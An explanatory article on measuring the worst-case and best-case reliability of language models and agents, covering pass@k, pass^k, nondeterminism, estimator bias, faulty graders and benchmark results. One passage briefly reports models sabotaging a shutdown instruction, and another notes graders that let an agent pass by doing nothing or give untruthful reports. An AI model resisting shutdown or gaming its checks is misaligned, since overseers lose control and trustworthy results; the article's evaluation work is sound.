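# Raising the Floor and Raising the Ceiling: Worst-Case Reliability and Peak Performance in Frontier AI Models

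## What are the floor and the ceiling of an AI model?

The ceiling of an AI model is the best output it can produce on a task, and its floor is the worst it will produce. The two differ because a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generates text partly at random. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next probabilities from the result. A person who sends the same prompt twice will therefore usually get two different answers, and one may be much better than the other.

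Each prompt thus has a distribution of answers, with a mean, a best end and a worst end. Published test scores are mostly means, which give little information about either end. Suppose model A scores 80 out of 100 on every run (one attempt at the task), while model B has a 90% chance of scoring 85 on each run and a 10% chance of scoring 35. Both models average 80, since 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35 = 80. Over ten runs, A's worst score is still 80. B has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of scoring 85 on all ten, and otherwise its worst score is 35, so its expected worst score is about 52. B's expected best score is 85, so it has both the higher ceiling and the lower floor.

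This expected minimum is called worst-at-k, where k is the number of answers. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had a model answer each of 60 clinical cases ten times and used worst-at-k to estimate the risk of a very bad answer. A small k can understate that risk. Model B's worst-at-2 is 75.5, but its worst-at-100 is about 35. B is still the better choice for someone who wants a slogan and can throw away nine drafts, while a clinic that acts on whatever answer it gets should prefer A.

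### Success rates over many runs

Many tasks are scored only as success or failure, such as whether a program passes its tests. A single number p, the chance that one run succeeds, then describes the whole distribution, and three measures follow from p.

- pass@1 = p, the share of single runs that succeed.
- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is what remains.
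- pass^k = p^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

The formulas assume that the runs are independent. At k = 1, all three are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and describes the ceiling, while pass^k falls towards zero and describes the floor.

| Success rate of one run | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 98.4% | 42.2% | over 99.9% | 5.6% |
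| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | over 99.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% | over 99.9% | 90.4% |

Even the last row is less comfortable than it looks. A model that succeeds 99% of the time has a slightly less than even chance of getting through 69 runs without a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the thing to work every time. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with the help of software tools.)

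Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming, on 164 small problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The success rate of a single run varied widely between problems. It was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for a sum over certain positions in a list, and 0.005 for decoding a simple cipher. By the formula above, at least one of a hundred attempts would decode the cipher about 39% of the time. Finding the successful attempt among the failures is easy only with a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that checks whether an output is correct. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. With a hundred samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests themselves selected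 the answer, but 44.5% when the model's own probabilities were used to select it.

Customer service has no such tests. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents change orders and flight bookings for simulated customers, therefore introduced pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. GPT-4o, then among the best models, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight runs on only about 25% of the tasks.

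That 25% is far higher than the 2% or so (0.61 to the eighth power) that the formula would give if GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every task. A benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over its tasks, and p varies from task to task. GPT-4o must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and quite likely to fail on others. A model that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model with an even chance on every task. But the first model's pass@10 and pass^10 are also both 50%, while the second model's are 99.9% and 0.1%.

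### Three meanings of "floor"

The floor discussed so far is the one over repeated runs of an identical prompt, so it measures only repeatability. *CARM* (2026), a training-methods paper that reports such a score, warns readers not to treat it as a measure of robustness to unfamiliar or hostile inputs.

One user may ask for the capital of France and another may ask which city is France's capital, and a dependable model should answer both correctly. The floor over rewordings is a model's worst result across such equivalent wordings. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the share of equivalent wordings of each question that a model answers correctly, and substituted it for p in the formulas for "at least one" and "all k". They compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, one model was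 better when a single success in five wordings was enough, and the other was better when all five had to succeed. The clearest pair, which showed the same pattern as models A and B, was two versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters on a test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points, but the older version was 10.0 points better on "all five" and 9.3 points worse on "at least one".

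The same study compared the effect of rewording a prompt with the effect of running it again. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings each, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. For Qwen-3 8B, a small model, the rates on a test of common misconceptions were 17.2% with different wordings and 6.6% with the same wording. A test that repeats one prompt will therefore tend to overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase things their own way.

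It is less clear how far this holds for the strongest models, since most of the models in that study were small. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked 20 short questions, nearly all factual, in a neutral form and with two irrelevant additions, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. Every model kept to a single position across all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions. But they counted contradictions rather than errors, and the questions were easy, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories, so the two results are compatible.

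A model also has a floor over tasks, meaning the things it is worst at. Researchers call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", a phrase from a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. This boundary does not follow human ideas of difficulty, so a model may handle a hard task and fail an easy one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of elementary tasks that combines repeated runs with close variants of each prompt. It contrasts gold-medal performance at a world programming final with failures to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam.

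Every model scores zero on some task, so a model's floor across tasks means little without a standard for comparison. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed comparing models with people. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. In their worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24, or 1.99 standard deviations above. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. The spread of these values across tasks gives a "jaggedness index". A model with the same value on every task has an index of zero, even if it is bad at all of them.

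Morris and colleagues call the level of ability a model has across all tasks its "general intelligence floor". Its individual strengths are spikes above this floor. They expect that raising the floor will make new spikes, including dangerous ones, more likely, because complicated plans need many skills at once. They propose measures and work through two tasks, but they do not test this hypothesis. Unlike the other two floors, this one does not depend on chance. For example, a model that misreads a certain sort of picture every time has a low floor over tasks but no variation between runs.

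### Where the variation comes from

Most of the run-to-run variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw of tokens favours the most probable ones, with lower temperatures favouring them more. Developers have a reason to leave some randomness in, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and a temperature of 0.8 gave the best pass@100.

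At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should give identical answers, but in practice they often don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traced the cause to the arithmetic. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, and so the order in which it adds. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so a user's answer can change with the number of other people using it. He also showed that the more common explanation, that the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, plays no part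 in ordinary text generation.

His experiment used Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. He sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When He replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, these versions slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, then built the method into it.

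Queens is in New York City, so that first fork did no harm. Forks matter more in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. A rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Agents' results can also vary because the tools they call may respond differently or at a different speed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of programming tasks and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Some of that variation remained at temperature zero.

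The fix for the arithmetic makes a model repeat the same answer even when that answer is wrong. Differences between answers also aren't always faults. Some are harmless differences in phrasing, and Graham and colleagues point out that a question may also have several reasonable readings, or the model may have no preference between the options. They cite an experiment in which models were told to finish a series of problems and also to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, but this resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear in the prompt which instruction took priority. Graham and colleagues then wrote 175 short questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer, and asked each one 20 times. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic held the same position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions,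 depending on the model. The test was designed to flag only glaring contradictions, so these figures probably overstate the models' consistency, but they do suggest that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from the questions.

### Random and systematic failures

A random failure occurs in only some runs of a task, while a systematic failure recurs in nearly every run. In the formulas, p is therefore somewhere in the middle for a task with random failures and close to zero for a task with systematic ones. If the failure is random, another run may well succeed, so the ceiling is far above the floor. If it is systematic, repeated runs produce the same mistake, so the ceiling on that task is as low as the floor.

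Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that rare errors can be systematic. They took school mathematics problems, replaced the names and numbers with blanks, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. The three models they tested were small and failed on very few versions. But in one problem for each model, a single value in a single blank accounted for between 81% and 86% of all the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, and Qwen2.5-Math wrongly converted cups to teaspoons whenever the problem mentioned one cup of water. Taking the majority answer of several runs filtered out the random errors but not these systematic ones, so the remaining errors became more concentrated as the number of runs increased.

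Whether a failure looks random therefore depends partly on what the user asks. If a model fails on 35 × 43, someone who sends it all sorts of calculations may see one error in several thousand and put it down to bad luck, but someone whose work involves that calculation will find the model broken.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the mixture by splitting a model's error into bias, the error of its typical answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around the typical one. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where every mistake is the same, to 1, where every mistake is a departure from the model's typical answer.

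Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes but not how many, so it is easy to misread as a measure of unreliability. Graham and colleagues ran the published code on invented answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1, the maximum, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. They regard this as a defect, and it is one for anyone who wants to know how often a model changes its answer. But both scores are reasonable as descriptions of the errors alone, because the first model's one mistake was unlike its usual answer. A model that was wrong once in a thousand runs would also score 1.

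## How is reliability measured?

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k use p, the true chance that one run of a task succeeds. Because p is unknown, testers run the model n times, count the successes c, and estimate p as c/n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that if many testers repeated the experiment, their estimates would average out at p. But substituting c/n for p in the two formulas gives results that are biased in a predictable direction.

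### Estimates from a limited number of runs

Chen and colleagues published an unbiased estimator for pass@k, and Yao and colleagues published the matching one for pass^k with τ-bench:

- estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k runs that can be chosen from the n runs. The estimate of pass^k is the share of these groups in which every run succeeded, and the estimate of pass@k is the share with at least one success. The number of runs, n, must be at least k and preferably well above it. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

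Suppose a model succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut of raising 8/10 to the eighth power gives 16.8%. To compare how reliable the two methods are, take a model whose true success rate on the task is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%. A test of ten runs could come out as follows.

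| Successes in 10 runs | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate of pass^8 | Shortcut, (c/10)^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average over many tests | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The unbiased estimator is correct on average, but individual tests give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. The shortcut is exactly right when the model happens to succeed eight times, but its average over many tests is far too high. Ten runs are too few for either method to be much use on a single task. Eight successes in ten are compatible with any success rate from about 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval), and so with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

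Over a benchmark of several hundred tasks, the unbiased estimator's errors largely cancel, but the shortcut's bias remains. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that the shortcut amounts to drawing k runs with replacement from the n observed runs, so it can count one success several times, as if each were a fresh run. For pass@k, the shortcut's estimate is too low rather than too high, so the shortcut makes the ceiling and the floor look closer together than they are.

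Both estimators also require that n and c count runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that if software counts the unit tests within one run instead, an agent can get a high score from a single failed attempt. An agent whose only program passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and an agent whose only program passes 2 of 5 gets 100%.

### Averages over tasks

A published mean success rate is not enough to calculate a benchmark's pass^k, because pass^k is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. A mean of 80% is compatible with any pass^8 from 17% (every task succeeds 80% of the time) to 80% (four tasks in five always succeed and the fifth never does). A model that always succeeds on the easy half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the hard half also has a mean of 80%, but its pass^8 is about 51%, the average of 100% on the easy half and 1.7% on the hard half.

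Faghih and colleagues note that, over two runs, the chance of at least one success (pass@2) and the chance of two successes (pass^2) always add up to twice the mean success rate (pass@1). So if two models have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass@2 has a pass^2 that is lower by the same amount.

Some testers want to measure consistency separately from ability. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3, the chance of solving a task in all three attempts, by pass@1, the chance of solving it in one. A model with an 80% chance on every task gets 0.64, while a model that always solves half the tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest gets 0.76. A ratio of 1 means that the model always succeeds on every task it can do at all. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest would also get 1, so the ratio means little without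 pass@1.

Averages can also hide tasks that a new version of a model does less reliably. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, and compares two versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose status changed. If 12 tasks become consistently solved and 3 stop being so, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. Even though the total improves, the 3 lost tasks matter to anyone who depended on them. Milletarì and Kundu report results for a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks. On 104 banking tasks, its mean success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of them. Many of the changes were probably noise, since only 46 of the 97 tasks whose rate rose or fell changed by more than the margin of error.

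### Scores instead of passes

For answers graded on a points scale, such as medical advice or essays, worst-at-k measures the floor. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* estimated it by computing the expected minimum of k scores drawn at random from the ten scores for each case. If nine answers score 85 and one scores 35, a random pair includes the bad one 20% of the time, so worst-at-2 is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75. If the only scores are 0 and 1, the same calculation gives the unbiased estimate of pass^k. Both measures have a weakness at k = 10, where only one group of ten is possible and a single answer determines the result for each case.

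The minimum over all runs is simpler, but each additional run can lower it and never raise it, so two minimums are comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the minimum together with the mean of the worst fifth of runs, a measure from finance that does not keep falling as runs are added.

Percentiles are another way to avoid relying on a single run. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared models' performance on requests that arrive in one message with their performance on requests that emerge over a conversation. It introduced two measures for each model:

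- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores, which nine runs in ten do not exceed
- unreliability = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is a score near a model's ceiling, and unreliability is the distance from that score down to one near its floor. Together, they can distinguish a model that has become worse overall from one that has become more erratic. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied both measures to ten models that answered questions over several messages. When the models had to answer from memory, aptitude fell and unreliability stayed about the same, so the whole distribution of scores had moved down. When they could consult retrieved documents, their best conversations stayed about as good, but unreliability rose. In one such condition, it rose by 5.1 to 7.8 points for all ten models. Mean scores alone would have shown a decline in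 both cases without distinguishing between them.

The 10th percentile doesn't reflect failures that occur in fewer than 10% of runs, though. A model that scores 85 in 95% of runs and zero in the other 5% has an aptitude of 85 and an unreliability of zero. The failures do lower the mean of its worst fifth of runs, to about 64. Missing them may be acceptable for a chatbot that helps with homework, but a hospital would want to detect a disastrous failure that occurs in one of every twenty runs.

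Pass rates also don't measure how severe a failure is, so a mishandled refund and a deleted database each count as one failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, therefore measures safety and predictability as well as consistency and robustness.

### Tests over equivalent wordings

All of these measures work equally well if the tester changes the wording between runs, in which case they measure the floor over rewordings. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a small benchmark. It recorded the best, worst and average result for each query over the original and its ten paraphrases, then averaged each of these over all queries. The final "worst" score describes a user who happens to choose the worst wording for every query. Because that wording may differ from query to query, the score is lower than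 any single style of prompt would produce. For multiple-choice questions, *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) proposes a similar test that gives a model credit only if it answers correctly under every tested order of the options.

Such a test requires paraphrases that keep the question's meaning, because a model that responds correctly to a change in meaning would look inconsistent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write paraphrases and filtered out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that the meaning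 was the same in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Those are good rates, but even a few bad paraphrases can greatly affect a measure that requires success on every wording. If 3% of paraphrases changed the meaning, about 22% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one bad one. The number of paraphrases matters too, since answering correctly on all twelve wordings of a question is harder than on all five. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues accounted for differences in the number of wordings by counting the correct ones and applying the unbiased estimators with k fixed at five.

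*Same Question, Different Answers* also shows that a model's average accuracy can stay stable while its individual answers change. Its 13 models answered questions on facts and mathematics with sampling randomness turned off. Rewording usually changed a model's accuracy by less than five points. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had the same accuracy whether it was scored on its answer to the original wording or on its most frequent result across all wordings, but the two disagreed on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. The 23% includes switches between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which are less serious. On school mathematics, which had no separate category for refusals, GPT-4.1 was right on some wordings and wrong on others for 15% of the questions, although its accuracy by majority vote differed from its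 original accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### How many runs a claim needs

It is easy to read too much into a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. Statisticians call this 3/n limit the rule of three.

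Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (for such small numbers, the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n). A hundred clean runs lower that limit to 3%. Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 if one fails. Demonstrating "five nines", the 99.999% success rate that engineers ask of telephone networks, would take about 300,000 clean runs.

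Standard software can conceal this. The usual margin of error for a success rate is based on the square root of p(1 − p)/n, with the observed rate c/n in place of p. When every run succeeds, c/n is 1 and the margin is zero, so a report on ten successful runs might read "100% ± 0". Milletarì and Kundu warn that this zero does not establish that the true rate is 100%. The margin is also zero when every run fails, even though the model may well be able to do the task once in fifty attempts.

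The bound also applies only to what the tester repeated. After 3,000 runs of one prompt without a failure, the tester has strong evidence about that prompt but none about any other. Running 3,000 different prompts once each gives a bound on the average failure rate for prompts of that kind, but the model may still fail every time on a few of them. For example, if the test doesn't include 35 × 43, no number of runs will reveal that the model cannot do it.

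### Variation between runs and variation between tasks

Tests of reliability such as τ-bench mix the two designs and run each of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks several times. Milletarì and Kundu set out how to calculate the uncertainty of the result. They arrange the data in levels, with scenarios such as banking or retail at the top, tasks within each scenario, and runs within each task. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the mean success rate (the square of its standard error) is the sum of two parts:

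variance of the mean = (variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M × N)

The first part exists because tasks differ in difficulty, so a different selection of tasks would have given a different mean. The second part comes from random variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second part, while adding more tasks reduces both.

In their worked example, a simulated agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times, and the tasks' true success rates are drawn uniformly from 0 to 100%. The agent's mean success rate is 48%. A tester who treated the 400 runs as independent would report a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, which gives an interval of 34% to 63%. Running each task 100 times would shrink the incorrect standard error further but barely change the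 correct one, because there would still be only 20 tasks. This mistake is common enough to matter in practice. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites a 2024 paper by Miller in which the correct standard errors were sometimes three or more times as large as those calculated by treating runs as independent.

Someone who wants to know only how an agent does on these 20 tasks can leave the first part out of the margin of error, which lowers the standard error in the example to 2.0 points. Most readers of a benchmark want to know how the agent will do on similar tasks of their own, so they need to include it. Even then, the formula assumes that the benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the tasks they care about. Milletarì and Kundu note that more runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

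This creates a conflict between measuring the average and measuring the floor. With a budget of 400 runs, the best way to estimate the average is to run 400 different tasks once each, which in the example would actually reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. But a tester has to repeat tasks to distinguish random failures from systematic ones, and with the same budget, that makes the estimate of the average less precise. Many benchmark designers chose single runs because they wanted to rank models by average ability, which is one reason good data on the floor are scarcer than data on the average.

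### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark that marks right answers as wrong gives misleading reliability scores, however well the runs are sampled. On Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard of AI agents, the *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench's airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50. In some, the answer key had the wrong passenger details or required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. Others had ambiguous instructions, or involved dates in the past that made the request impossible. When the answer key conflicts with the policy, an agent that follows the policy will fail the task in every run, which looks like a systematic failure of the agent. If all 24 faults had this effect, a flawless agent would score 52% on pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8.

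Princeton HAL also offers a clean version with the remaining 26 tasks. It has fewer false failures but a wider margin of error. By the formula above, reducing the number of tasks from 50 to 26 increases the uncertainty from the choice of tasks by about 40%. *SEATauBench*, among others, uses a corrected edition of the airline and retail tasks instead.

*SALUS* (2026) found faults on a similar scale to τ-bench's in BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. Manual review of a random sample of 200 tasks found errors in 68 (34%). BIRD's maintainers had revised the benchmark in November 2025, but their revision changed only 21 of those 68 tasks.

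Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem for measuring worst-case reliability than for measuring average performance. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that scores 95% might be perfect, or it might be making real mistakes that everyone attributes to the labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by revising examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguities. The best models of the time still failed some of the revised problems, including elementary-school math word problems, and the noisy labels had hidden these failures.

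### Faulty graders

The program that checks a run against the key can also make mistakes, either failing correct work or passing incorrect work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, *Veritas* (2026) found that the reference solutions failed the benchmark's own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, though the study's installation may have caused some of these failures. *VerifierBench* (2026) found the opposite fault on 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the grading program counted skipped tests as passed. On three tasks from a different programming benchmark, the grading program had several faults, including one that gave full credit when the report contained no test results, so an agent could pass by doing nothing.

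Grading errors have a larger effect on measures that combine many runs. False failures most distort estimates of the floor. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of correct runs at random, a perfect agent has a pass@1 of 98% but a pass^8 of only 85%. False passes most distort estimates of the ceiling. If a grader wrongly passes 2% of incorrect runs at random, an agent that never succeeds has a pass@100 of 87%.

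One remedy is to recheck recorded scores. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, reran the benchmark's own grader on agents' saved output from 108 professional tasks. Some runs recorded as passes now scored zero. They also checked whether the agent had actually computed its answer, whether its final report was truthful, and whether five repeats gave similar scores. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 met all four conditions. That figure is somewhat harsh, because passes they could not regrade also counted as untrustworthy.

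Sediqin and colleagues excluded repeat runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a crashed server or an exhausted account. This is right for comparing models, but a company measuring its own service should count those failures, because a customer whose booking did not go through will care less about whose fault it was.

### AI models as graders

A simple program can't check whether medical advice is sound or an essay is clear, and human experts are slow and expensive, so testers often have another language model do the grading. The results then depend partly on how reliable that model is as a grader. Giving an answer the same score each time is weak evidence that a model grades accurately, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) showed. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each graded 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100.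 Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But the correlation of their scores with the average of nine human graders was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On average, Llama's scores were 23 points higher than the human average, and Qwen's were 9.5 points higher.

The human graders in that experiment agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the judges were at fault. But both judges were old, small models, and they graded answers from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards. The figures therefore provide little evidence about today's best judges. With any judge, repeated grading reveals random errors but not systematic ones, such as always scoring too generously.

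Newer judges also disagree with each other. *WHBench* (2026), a test of models' answers on women's health, had both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 label answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. They chose the same label for 51.6% of the answers. Corrected for chance agreement, this gives a kappa of 0.238, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Yet they ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Errors on individual answers mostly cancel in a model's average, so noisy judges can still rank models well.

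An AI judge's random scoring errors tend to cancel in an average, but not in a minimum. Suppose every answer from a model deserves 80 points, and the judge's scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 10. The average of ten scores will be about 80, but the expected lowest score is about 65, because taking the minimum selects the answer that the judge scored furthest below its true value. The model would appear to have a low floor even though its quality never varied. A worst-at-k score from an AI judge therefore partly reflects the judge's errors, and a tester who reports one should have a person read the lowest-scoring answers.

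Human ratings are also not always reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three expert raters assessed chatbot answers on mental health. Only about 27% of the variance in their ratings reflected real differences between the answers, and the rest was disagreement and measurement error. They agreed least on a safety question, whether the chatbot kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. When experts differ this much, a low score may reflect the choice of rater more than the quality of the answer, and worst-case reliability has no exact value.

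Where people do agree, testers still have to compare the judge with them, and the cost of human labels limits how often they do it. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use fewer labels. Several other AI models first grade all the answers, which is cheap, and the testers calculate how well the judge agrees with those models. They then draw 20 random subsets of the answers and send human experts the one on which this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, this method estimated the judge's agreement with people with 18.7% less error than a random subset of the same size, and it needed about a third fewer human labels to reach the same accuracy. It works as long as a subset that is typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

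## How low is the floor of today's models?

In late 2026, the best models answer easy questions correctly in 96% to 98% of single runs. But when they have to answer a question and three close variants correctly every time, they fail on about one question in seven. On longer jobs, such as changing a hotel booking in line with company policy, the most dependable agent in one large test succeeded in all 20 runs on fewer than half of the tasks. These figures depend on the models, but also on how the testers chose the tasks and how many successes in a row they required.

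### Elementary questions

Humanity's First Exam is a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks. To build it, Kelly and colleagues collected 500 prompts from widely shared social-media posts in which new models failed at something simple, from public lists of AI failures, and from elementary reasoning exams. They sorted the prompts by the skill each one needed, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new questions for each skill, so that models could not have memorised the answers.

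A new question, or seed, qualified only if it was easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and likely to make a leading model look absurd for getting it wrong. Five models also attempted each question four times, and at least one of the 20 attempts had to fail. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Of the 544 prompts, 316 include a picture. One of these shows a neon sign, and the model has to name the colour of every word's third letter.

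The main score is family pass^4. A model passes a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly four times, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or code. Under the unbiased estimator, one mistake among a family's 24 answers would cut the model's score on that family from 1 to 1/3, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that prompt avoid the mistake.

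*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) lists scores for several of the 18 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of single runs correct and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a family pass^4 of 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%, and the weakest model had 18.6%. The five best models averaged 85.8%.

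All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the matching measure of the ceiling. But scores on this measure ranged only from 98.5% to 100% among 12 representative models, including the weakest, so models on this benchmark differ almost entirely in their floors.

A model with an independent 97% chance of success on every attempt would get all 16 answers right 61% of the time (0.97^16). The five best models got all 16 right much more often, at close to the 89% rate that the hypothetical model would achieve on four attempts at a single prompt (0.97^4). Their mistakes must therefore cluster in a small number of families.

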